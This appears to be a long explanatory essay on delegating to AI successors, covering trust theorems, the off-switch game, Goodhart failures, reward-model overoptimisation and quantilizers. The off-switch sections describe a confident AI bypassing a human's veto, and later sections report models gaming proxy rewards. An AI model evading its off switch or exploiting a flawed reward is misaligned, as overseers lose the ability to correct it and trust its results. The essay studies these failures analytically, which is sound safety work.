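If the human decides, either option is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If she delegates, the AI will choose correctly in both states, so delegating is worth 1. This is a small case of Vingean reflection, because she knows that the AI will choose the right option although she does not know which one it will be.

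The human totally trusts the AI but does not reflect it. If she learned that its credence in a was 0.8, she would become certain of a, because the AI has that credence only when a is the true state. Her own reasoning would then add to the AI's opinion, so if she could hear that opinion and had time to think about it, she might do better to consult the AI than to hand over the decision.

*Local Trust* makes the same point about experts in a single subject. Alice forecasts rain with a confidence of 0, 25, 75 or 100%. If you learn that she is at least 75% confident, you become 75% confident, but if you learn that she is exactly 75% confident, you become only 70% confident. You would still rather let her handle any bet on rain than decide without her, though it would be even better to hear her forecast and correct it. You can trust an expert on a subject this limited without reflecting her, even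 if she is certain what her own opinions are.

Most delegation probably needs only this limited kind of trust. Herrmann and colleagues note that people rarely have total trust in practice, since total trust covers every decision anybody could describe. The theorem also assumes shared values, and the conditions become much stricter when values may differ.

### Later beliefs that come from more thinking

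In these models, the future self knows more because it has seen more evidence. Conditioning assumes logical omniscience, so it cannot represent a successor that knows more because it has thought for longer.

Logical induction, the betting market in mathematical statements, is a way to study this kind of trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved several theorems about how the market's prices relate to its own later prices. One is similar to the weighted average in the weather example. The market's expectation of a quantity today approximately equals its expectation today of what its expectation will be on a later day, and the gap shrinks towards zero as the market matures. For example, today's prices may make every value of a distant digit of π equally likely, and also make it nearly certain that the market will have calculated the digit by next year. The expected change in each value's price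 is still approximately zero.

The reason is similar to the one behind van Fraassen's bets. If today's prices were regularly lower than the prices the market expected later, a trader could keep buying early and selling late, and logical induction rules out that kind of exploitation. Here, though, real trading within the market corrects its mistakes, whereas the woman with the forecast had only a hypothetical bookmaker.

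Another theorem, on *self-trust*, is closer to the condition that Dorst and colleagues use. Write Pₙ for the market's probabilities on day n and P_f(n) for those on a later day. For a statement φ and a number p, the result is roughly:

Pₙ(φ | P_f(n)(φ) > p) ≥ p, approximately.

Conditional on its later probability for φ being above p, the market already gives φ a probability of about p or more. The theorem has to blur the threshold, so that later probabilities very close to p count only partly, because exact deference can fail for statements that refer to the market itself. One such statement is "Tomorrow's probability for this statement will be at most one half." If tomorrow's probability is above one half, the statement is false, so no agent that learned this should defer to tomorrow's probability.

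These theorems give an agent a reason to rely on conclusions it has not yet reached, without assuming logical omniscience. But they describe what happens in the long run and don't specify when the trust becomes justified. They also concern beliefs, and Eisenstat's tiling result needed a further assumption to extend this trust to one's later choices. Finally, the later prices come from the same market after more computation, so the question of whether somebody has replaced it with a different market doesn't arise.

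That last restriction matters most for Demski's current project on when a human inductor should trust an AI inductor. According to his profile at MATS, he starts with simplified formal arguments, tracks what they assume and makes them more realistic over time. If the work succeeds, he expects it to produce advice for people who build systems such as language models.

The self-trust theorems do not answer his question, because they do not relate one market's prices to another's. If the human inductor can see the AI's prices, one of the human inductor's traders could copy them, and that trader would gain influence if the copied prices kept proving right. The human inductor could then come to trust the AI based on its track record. But a track record can include only questions that someone has settled, and people will often want an AI's opinion on questions they cannot settle before they have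 to act.

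## Delegating to an agent whose values may differ

Total trust is the right test for handing over every decision only if the successor shares the initial agent's values. People often delegate without that assurance. An investor pays an adviser fees she would rather keep, and a patient relies on a doctor who gives the case less time than the patient would like. Herrmann and colleagues use these examples to argue that competence can make up for a difference in values. They describe a successor by its accuracy (how good its beliefs are), its values and its *reach* (the acts available to it, and therefore the problems it will face).

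### When to hand over everything

Suppose a human with utility function u is unsure what an AI believes and what it values. Let K be a full description of the AI's beliefs and its utility function V. E_π is the human's expectation, as before, and E_K is the expectation of an AI that fits K. Theorem 3.4 of the paper states that the human should be willing to delegate every decision exactly when, for every possible K and every pair of acts a and b:

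if E_π[u(a) | K] > E_π[u(b) | K], then E_K[V(a)] > E_K[V(b)].

If learning K would leave her preferring a to b, the AI must already prefer a to b. In other words, if she learned what the AI believes and values, she would come to share its preferences. She would also agree with it, ties aside, about which of any two events is more likely.

The proof constructs a decision that she should have kept for herself. Suppose that on learning K she would prefer a, but an AI that fits K would choose b. Now consider a choice between two compound acts that lead to a and b respectively if K is true, and to the same result if K is false. The choice matters only when K is true, and then the AI chooses the act that leads to b, although she would prefer a.

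The argument requires the AI to have *clarity*, meaning that it is certain of its own beliefs and values. An AI that fits K therefore ignores what would happen if K were false. The available acts must include compounds of this kind, as well as two acts with guaranteed outcomes, one of which she prefers to the other. Finally, if the AI is indifferent between two options, there must be some chance of its picking either. Otherwise, it could be indifferent where she has a preference and still always pick the option she prefers.

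The theorem depends heavily on clarity, the AI's certainty about its own credences. The AI in the earlier two-state example lacks clarity, because when a is true it gives a probability of 0.2 to b, where its credences would be different. The human totally trusts that AI. Yet learning that its credence in a is 0.8 would make her certain of a, and she would then accept a gamble that pays 1 in a and loses 10 in b, which the AI would refuse. So part of the theorem's strictness comes from clarity and has nothing to do with values.

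The requirement on values is still severe. An adviser might be excellent in every way except that he prefers a fund that returns 4.9% and pays him a commission over an equally safe fund that returns 5%. Even if the investor learned everything about him, she would still prefer the 5% fund. He therefore fails the condition, and she should keep at least that decision for herself.

### A bet on rain

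Delegating a limited class of decisions requires much less. In an example from the paper, someone will offer the human a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She does not yet know the price, x dollars, and gives rain a probability of 0.5. The AI shares her values and will have a credence in rain of either 0.6 or 0.4. She thinks the AI is far too cautious, and that it will certainly rain if the AI's credence is 0.6 and certainly won't if it is 0.4. Her expected profit is as follows.

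| Price of the ticket | If she decides | If the AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| Below $0.40 | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x |
| $0.40 to $0.50 | 0.5 − x | 0.5(1 − x) |
| $0.50 to $0.60 | 0 | 0.5(1 − x) |
| Above $0.60 | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse, and at mid-range prices it is better because the AI buys only when it is going to rain. She and the AI still disagree about particular tickets. If the price were $0.90 and she learned that the AI's credence was 0.6, she would want to buy and the AI would refuse.

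Herrmann and colleagues state in the published version that this disagreement is only about beliefs. A small change extends the example to values. Suppose the seller secretly pays the AI a commission on each ticket, so the AI buys whenever the price is below its credence plus the commission. With a commission of up to 10 cents, the human still never does worse by delegating, because the AI buys regardless of the weather only at prices up to $0.50, which she would have paid anyway. With a commission of 15 cents, the AI also buys regardless of the weather at prices between $0.50 and $0.55, where she expects to lose money.

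### Different agents meet different problems

So far we have assumed that the human and the AI face the same decisions. But people usually have to delegate before they know what will come up, and a more capable agent will run into problems that the human never would. Herrmann and colleagues give the examples of high-stakes automated negotiations and manipulation techniques that humans lack. The human therefore has to compare how well she would do on the problems she would face with how well the AI would do, by her standards, on the problems it would face.

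Suppose the landowner from the reforestation example receives proposals for her plain, half of them worth 10 to her and half worth −10. A weak successor shares her values exactly but judges only 60% of proposals correctly. It accepts the ones it judges good, so each proposal brings her an average of 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 1. A capable successor judges 95% correctly but cares less than she does about ponds. Every project it carries out fills in a pond, which reduces the project's value to her by 1. Each proposal then brings her an average of 0.475 × 9 − 0.025 × 11 = 4, so she should prefer the capable successor despite the difference in values.

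Now suppose that the capable successor also attracts offers that nobody would have made to her or to the weak one, such as a deal to drain every marsh in the valley in return for planting rights. It accepts these, and each is worth −100 to her. If they make up one proposal in twenty, her average falls to 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 100 = −1.2, and she would be better off with the weak successor. The weak successor becomes the better choice once such offers make up just under 3% of the total. The capable successor's judgement and values have not changed, but its indifference to ponds does her more harm now that it can drain marshes as well.

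Delegating can also help when the agent has more options. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can choose whether to open each of three boxes. Bob, who has the same beliefs and values, can also open two more that contain only prizes. Alice makes an average of 0.67 a box and Bob 1.9, so she would gain by delegating even if he charged her 1 a box. Even an agent that tried to minimise her payoff would be worth using if its worst option were better than her best.

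Herrmann and colleagues also propose a score for comparisons like these, where lower is better. It adds the losses from accepting bad gambles to the winnings missed by refusing good ones, then subtracts the winnings from accepting good ones. This can give the wrong answer because it counts a missed win twice, once as an error and once as an absent gain. For example, if a gamble is equally likely to win 3 or lose 4, accepting it scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and refusing it scores 1.5. Accepting therefore gets the better score, despite an expected loss of 0.5. In another of their examples, delegating gets the better score although the payoffs in their appendix average about −$2, while leaving every box shut pays nothing. Comparing expected payoffs directly, as in the landowner's case, avoids the problem and doesn't affect their point about reach.

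### Bosses and subordinates

In their work on the principal-agent problem, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish the right to decide from effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate each look into a set of possible projects. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability p, and the subordinate does so with probability q. The boss's favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α is at most 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Leaving out the cost of her own research, her two options are worth:

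keeping the right to decide: pB + (1 − p)qαB

delegating it: qαB + (1 − q)pB.

Keeping control is worth pq(1 − α)B more than delegating. Delegation can therefore be the better choice only if it changes how hard people work. Aghion and Tirole argue that it does, since a subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more reason to look for good projects. With B = 10, α = 0.8 and p = q = 0.5, keeping control is worth 7 and delegating is worth 6.5. If the freedom to decide raises q to 0.7 and p stays the same, delegating is worth 7.1.

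An AI may not need this encouragement. The more relevant case is a boss who learns nothing (p = 0). Keeping authority and delegating it are then both worth qαB to her, because she approves whatever the subordinate proposes and never uses her right to refuse. People who supervise a much more capable AI may be close to this position. Blind approval is safe in the model because Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project never hurts the boss. In a footnote, they consider an extra project that the subordinate would like but that would harm her. They suggest forbidding it in advance or, if its effects come to light only later, giving her a veto. Either way, she has to recognise the harm, which becomes harder as the successor does more that she doesn't understand.

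Economists disagree about whether a boss who delegates benefits from keeping a veto. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, finds that a boss should delegate to a better-informed subordinate, rather than ask for advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her own uncertainty. He also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, disputes that delegation is generally better than a veto and offers a model in which it is not.

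### The off-switch game

An off switch lets a human veto a machine's actions as long as the machine leaves the switch working. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would leave it working. The AI wants what is best for a human and is considering an action worth U to her, but it is unsure what U is. It can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off for a result of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off.

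Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2. If the human knows what she wants and chooses rationally, waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she will stop the action whenever it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the AI thinks U could be either positive or negative. Her decision gives the AI free information, as in Good's theorem.

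Real people make mistakes. If the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait is:

σ² × (average slope of the human's response) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides its best guess).

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as its value to her rises. The AI is less willing to wait the more confident it is and the more often she errs. Suppose, more simply, that she makes the wrong choice 10% of the time. The AI in the example still prefers to wait, which is now worth 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 4 = 5. But an AI that was 95% sure the action was good would expect 9 from acting and only 8.5 from waiting, so it would bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the toddler should not be able to switch the car off.

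A successor that understands people better will have less of the uncertainty that makes it defer to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that an AI without uncertainty will interfere with its off switch when the human is not fully rational. Designers could make the AI less certain than its evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this makes it less useful, and even less so when it has more actions to choose from. Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) adds that an AI might not value learning, or might not be certain that it would learn what people prefer.

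The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI has some code for deleting files. Only the AI knows whether the code is old or new, and only the human knows whether her operating system is old or new. The four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth 3 on the old system and −1 on the new one, while new code is worth −5 on the old system and 5 on the new one. If the AI always asks, the human does best by allowing the code only on the new system, for an average of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is 1.75. So the best policy sometimes has the AI act without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goals. Garber and colleagues also prove that if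 the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, the AI can do as well as possible without ever asking her.

In all these versions, the AI is trying to serve the human and is at worst mistaken about how. Theorem 3.4 also covers an AI that knows exactly what the human wants but has a different goal. Such an AI has no reason of this kind to leave the switch alone.

### Successors of any capability

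Demski and Garrabrant want an account of delegation that holds however capable the successor is. Theorem 3.4 meets this requirement because its condition does not depend on capability. But the theorem assumes agents that perfectly maximise expected utility, and Herrmann and colleagues accept that AI systems rarely do. They reply that if delegating everything requires near-perfect alignment even when the agents are transparent and rational, it will hardly be easier when they are opaque.

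A difference in values is less dangerous when delegation is limited, but how limited it is depends on what the successor can do. If the landowner loses D instead of 100 on each harmful offer, the share of offers that are harmful can reach 3/(4 + D) before the weak successor becomes the better choice. When D is 10,000, that share is 0.03%. If the successor's capability is unlimited, D has no upper limit, so no share above zero is safe in every case. A more capable successor may also bring larger benefits, but the landowner would have to weigh them against harms she may be unable to imagine.

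Herrmann and colleagues suggest that people could learn when to delegate by trying it repeatedly and tracking the results, but note that this becomes less useful as the stakes rise. People can also restrict what the successor can do, for example by letting it choose among proposals but not negotiate new ones. The landowner would then keep the average of 4 and avoid the marsh deals, as long as the successor could not get around the restriction. She would also give up any good deals that only the successor could have made.

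## Proxies that fail under selection: regressional and extremal Goodhart

A successor can do harm even when it does exactly what the initial agent asked. The landowner who wants her plain to be a good place again cannot write that goal down, so she might ask for as many living trees as possible. The tree count is a *proxy*, a measurable target that stands in for what she wants. It works well enough while nobody tries very hard to raise it, because plains that people like tend to have trees. But a successor that compares thousands of planting schemes may choose one that packs the plain with saplings and leaves no room for birds, paths or a view.

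*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises the proxy. MIRI's essay quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A more capable successor makes the problem worse because it can consider more options and is better at finding the highest-scoring ones. Those options are the most likely to owe their scores to a flaw in the proxy.

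The essay distinguishes four kinds of failure, which tend to appear in this order as optimisation gets stronger:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is a noisy measure of the goal, and selecting for high scores also selects for lucky noise.
- *Causal*: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising one does not raise the other.
- *Extremal*: selection reaches unusual options, where the proxy and the goal no longer go together.
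- *Adversarial*: another agent manipulates the proxy.

Regressional and extremal failures need nothing more than a search for high scores. Nobody has to misunderstand cause and effect or try to cheat.

### Why the best score disappoints

A basketball coach who picks players by height alone will get a better team than one who picks at random, but she will be disappointed if she expects her players to be as exceptional in ability as in height.

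Let V be the true value of a candidate, X the error in measuring it, and S = V + X the score. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with an average of 0, the expected true value of a candidate with score s is:

E(V | S = s) = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The formula shrinks each score towards the average, and more so when the measurement is noisier. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a version for averages other than 0.

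Suppose true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, so the formula halves every score. The table shows the average result when an agent picks the highest-scoring candidate.

| Number of candidates | Score of the chosen candidate | True value of the chosen candidate | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

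The errors average 0 across all the candidates, but the winner's error tends to be positive because overestimated candidates are more likely to win. Decision theorists call this the *optimizer's curse*. A successor that examines 10,000 candidates instead of 100 will disappoint the initial agent more, but it will also find a better candidate. If this is the only kind of Goodhart failure present, true value keeps rising with the score.

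The damage comes from taking the score at face value. Suppose the initial agent has an option it knows is worth 2. The best of 100 candidates, with a score of 3.5, looks much better but is worth only 1.8 on average, so the agent should keep what it has. Shrinking the scores can also change which candidate ranks first if some scores are noisier than others. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks only to 1.6.

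### Correcting the score

The shrunken score is a *Bayes estimate*, which combines a measurement with what the agent already believed about how common different values and errors are. Even when all candidates face the same kind of error, such an estimate can help the agent choose a better candidate. In an example from MIRI's essay, true values are normally distributed with a variance of 1, and the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability.

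An agent that picks the highest raw score will choose the best of the candidates that happened to get +10 and ignore the rest. But a score of 11.2 almost certainly means a true value of 1.2, and a score of −8.1 almost certainly means 1.9. The agent should therefore prefer the second candidate, although its score is 19.3 points lower. With 100 candidates, this correction raises the average true value of the choice from about 2.2 to 2.5, as good as if there had been no error. (The earlier formula would not help here. It assumes normally distributed errors, and would just divide every score by 101.)

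This remedy has two limits, according to MIRI. First, the calculation is often intractable. For example, it may take far too much computing power to estimate how well a rule learned from past data will do on new data. Second, the estimate is trustworthy only under *realizability*, the assumption that one of the hypotheses the agent considers is true. This isn't guaranteed for an embedded agent, because it is smaller than its world.

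A wrong assumption about the noise can make the agent greatly overestimate the candidate it chooses. Suppose the agent believes the errors have a standard deviation of 1 when it is really 3. The best of 100 scores averages about 7.9, which the agent shrinks to 4.0, but the chosen candidate is really worth about 0.8.

### Outside the familiar range

A forester who has measured growth at 200 and 400 trees an acre can estimate it at 300 fairly safely. This is *interpolation*, and her main worry is noise. If she extends the trend to 40,000 trees an acre, she is *extrapolating*, and the bigger problem is that the trend will no longer hold, because trees at that density will choke each other. MIRI's essay uses this distinction to separate regressional from extremal Goodhart.

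Developers encounter extremal failures when they train a language model to get high scores from a *reward model*, a second model trained on comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Gao and colleagues suggest that if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may score longer answers more highly even at lengths where extra words no longer help. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

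Weak optimisation gives no warning of such failures because it rarely reaches the unusual options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example that makes this easy to calculate. A language model can give three answers:

- a good one, with a quality of 0.9 and a reward of 0.62, which it gives 49% of the time
- a mediocre one, with a quality of 0.6 and a reward of 0.48, also 49% of the time
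- a bad one, with a quality of 0.4 and a reward of 0.64, 2% of the time.

The reward is positively correlated with quality, so it looks like a useful proxy. Suppose the system drafts several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called *best-of-n*.

| Drafts | Chance of keeping the bad answer | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
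| 20 | 33% | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Anyone who tested the system with up to four drafts would see reward and quality rise together and have good reason to try more. But at 100 drafts, quality is far below its starting level even though reward is the highest yet.

In principle, an agent with a good enough prior could allow for failures like this. But the realizability problem is more serious here, because a strong optimiser searches for proposals that score well under that prior. MIRI points out that nobody would trust a human's judgement of proposals optimised to impress that human. The problem would therefore remain even if an AI's judgements of value matched a human's perfectly.

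### When harder selection still pays

How much an agent gains from harder selection depends on how rare large errors are. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does for financial returns. A normal distribution is *light-tailed*. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider an agent that accepts only options whose score V + X is above some bar, and then raises the bar indefinitely. If V and X are independent, there are two main results:

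- If the errors are light-tailed and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the accepted options grows without limit.
- If the errors are heavy-tailed and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the average true value returns to what it was before any selection.

Each result needs a slightly stronger condition on the tail than the names suggest. Kwa and colleagues call the second outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, but in these theorems the term means that the agent gains nothing, not that it suffers a disaster.

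The result depends on how an option is most likely to reach a high score. If the true value V and the error X are both normal with the same spread, a score of 10 most often comes from about 5 of each, so high scorers have high true values. Suppose instead that the chance of an error greater than x is 1/x³. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 100 to score 100. An option with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 99, which is only 3% more likely. A higher true value hardly improves an option's chances, so the options that reach that score are about as good as the ones that don't.

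Developers often try to prevent such failures by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. If Q(x) is the original probability of an output x and P(x) is the new one, the usual measure of the change is the *KL divergence*:

KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over all outputs x.

KL divergence is measured in *nats* when it is computed with natural logarithms. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an average reward as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like.

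Suppose that one in a million of a model's outputs gets a reward of 10,000 by mistake. Changing the model to produce such outputs one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 10, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.006 nats. Drafting two answers and keeping the better one gives a divergence of 0.19 nats. If the reward's tail were light, and an output with that reward had an original probability of e^(−10,000), the same change would give a divergence of about 10 nats.

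This shows that bad policies with low penalties exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models and found that their rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would reward unusually highly, but the best text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

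Light tails are not enough if errors depend on true value. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, V is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. Otherwise the error is 0. Very high scores then come almost entirely from large errors in the middle range, so the true value of the accepted options levels off as the bar rises. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options at the top of the middle range need slightly smaller errors to clear the bar. Kwa and colleagues think such dependence probably explains why real reward models fail under optimisation despite their light tails.

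### Quantilizers

A *quantilizer* is an agent designed to optimise a proxy only up to a point. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper whose abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), warns about a program that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer works as follows:

1. It starts from a *trusted distribution*, a way of choosing actions at random for which the average size of the proxy's error is at most c.
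2. It ranks the actions by the proxy and discards all but the top fraction f, measured by probability.
3. It chooses at random from what is left, keeping the relative probabilities of the trusted distribution.

The third step makes each remaining action 1/f times as likely as before. The size of an error is never negative, so the remaining actions contributed at most c to the original average. The quantilizer's expected error is therefore at most c/f. If the average error is 0.001 and the quantilizer keeps the top 1% of actions, the bound is 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1.

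For example, suppose one action in a thousand has an error of 1 and all the others have none. In the worst case, all the bad actions are in the top 1%, where they make up a tenth of the actions. The quantilizer then picks a bad action 10% of the time, for an expected error of 0.1. An agent that took the highest-scoring action could pick a bad one every time.

The guarantee holds for any distribution of errors, which is an advantage over a penalty on KL divergence. In the heavy-tailed example, the model made certain outputs a thousand times more likely with almost no penalty. A quantilizer that keeps the top 1% can't make any action more than a hundred times more likely.

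*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) proves a related result for an agent that chooses at random among situations with an observed reward of at least δ. If the observed reward is false in q of these n situations, the agent's average true reward is at least δ(1 − q/n). With δ = 0.9 and false observed rewards in 10 of 200 situations, this lower bound is 0.855. An agent that sought the highest observed reward could spend all its time in a situation with a true reward of zero.

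But somebody has to supply the trusted distribution and estimate c. The obvious choice of distribution is what people already do, which limits how far the successor can surpass them. If people would take a certain brilliant action only once in a billion tries, the quantilizer needs an f of one in a billion to favour it strongly. With c at 0.001, the bound on the expected error is then a million, which is no protection. MIRI also warns that raising the acceptable level of risk seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

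A quantilizer may also fail to preserve itself. It lacks the tiling property because it has no special reason to give its successors the same restraint. Building a successor that maximises the proxy may well be among the top 1% of actions by that proxy, since such a successor would score highly. The guarantee would still limit the expected error of that choice if c accounted for everything the successor might do, but to estimate c, the initial agent would then have to judge a successor it cannot predict.

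### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022, using models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then tracked the gold score as they optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

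The proxy score kept going up, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this *overoptimisation*. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose the curve's form using data for up to 1,000 drafts and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

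Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between α and the slope of the proxy score mainly to regressional Goodhart, and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. Simple noise like that in the 100-candidate example cannot explain the decline, because it never makes true value fall as the score rises.

A language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This seems to contradict the idea that stronger successors make the problem worse. But the researchers compared only these two sizes, and a larger model does not necessarily search harder for the proxy's mistakes. They also warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy. And because the gold model stood in for people, the experiment could not detect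 when people would approve of answers that only look good.

The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem. A later survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes.

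*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model to answer legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model missed 141 that it had answered correctly before training and corrected only 4 that it had missed. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

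A falling score on a trusted test is a useful warning that a proxy is failing, but the score does not always fall when the proxy fails. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that when robots learned from a reward model that judged images, their overall success rate rose while one type of failure became more common. An average score can therefore improve while performance gets worse in the cases that matter most to the initial agent.

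Developers can train a new reward model as the language model changes, so that the proxy's training data covers the answers it now has to score. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of optimisation into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd × log k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two therefore raises the score as much as going from two to four, but the extra rounds do not reduce regressional Goodhart. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tests another remedy, in which a trusted judge checks some of the answers during training. Frequent checks reduced the undeserved reward that the model received, but they require a judge who can recognise a good answer, and an initial agent may not have one.

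### How much optimisation a proxy can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a simple law for how the amount of preference data affects overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a proportion p of all answers is relevant to any given question. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain is at most:

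σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6. The ceiling is then 3.9σ, and moving more than 7.6 nats from the original model cannot raise it. A million comparisons would raise it only to 4.5σ. The practical advice is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M), much more slowly than M or √M. The experiment barely distinguishes √(log M) from log M, which fitted slightly better in two of the noisy tests. It also used no human judges and selected among answers that a fixed language model had already written.

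The ceiling limits how much a proxy can help, but not how much harm it can do. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider an AI that knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed proxy that depends only on outcomes. They call the result catastrophic if it is much worse than what a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's goals would achieve. For example, a robot with random controls falls over and lies there, which is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world.

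Their main theorem sets a minimum for how much information about the designer's true goals a safe proxy must contain. This minimum is the product of a factor that grows as safe outcomes become rarer and a factor of 1/p, where p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. Suppose rewards range up to 1, the safety threshold is 0.5, and maximising an arbitrary goal yields close to 0, so that the baseline in their formula is 0.01. The first factor is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need 23 times as many comparisons as Gao and colleagues collected. If p is one in a trillion, she would need 2.3 trillion comparisons.

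The weakest assumption is that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but real reward models are useful because they generalise. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that the requirement remains enormous if similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. They leave less extreme forms of generalisation to future work. The theorem is better evidence that a fixed proxy can become dangerous as capability grows than of when that will happen.

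Their remedy is to limit how hard the AI optimises. They prove that even if a proxy can contain very little information, some proxy optimised to some level does better than an uninformed policy, as long as some of the best uninformed policies are sometimes better than others. They call this *Goldilocks' Law*. It guarantees that a suitable level exists, but not that the designer can find it. The three-answer example shows why small trials may mislead her about what that level is.

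## Proxies that fail when acted on or gamed: causal and adversarial Goodhart

In *causal Goodhart*, a proxy is correlated with the goal, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. MIRI's essay gives the example of someone who notices that people carry umbrellas on rainy days and tries to end a drought by carrying one.

Nobody makes this mistake with umbrellas, because everyone knows why they go with rain. But suppose the landowner notices that the healthier parts of her plain have more birds, and does not know that wet soil is good for both:

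bird count ← wet soil → health of the plain

Wetness, bird count and health are each measured on a scale where the average plot scores 0. Wetness is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and bird count and health each equal wetness plus their own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The landowner asks her successor for a bird count of 2, and the result depends on how the successor achieves it.

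| What the successor does | Average bird count | Average health |
|---|---|---|
| Buys plots that already have a count of 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Puts out feeders on average plots | 2 | 0 |
| Restores streams until every plot has a wetness of 2 | 2 | 2 |

Buying plots runs into only regressional Goodhart, since half of a high count is luck. The feeders are an example of causal Goodhart. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which introduced the four kinds, uses this difference as a test. Causal Goodhart goes away if the agent picks among situations where the proxy is already high instead of intervening to raise it.

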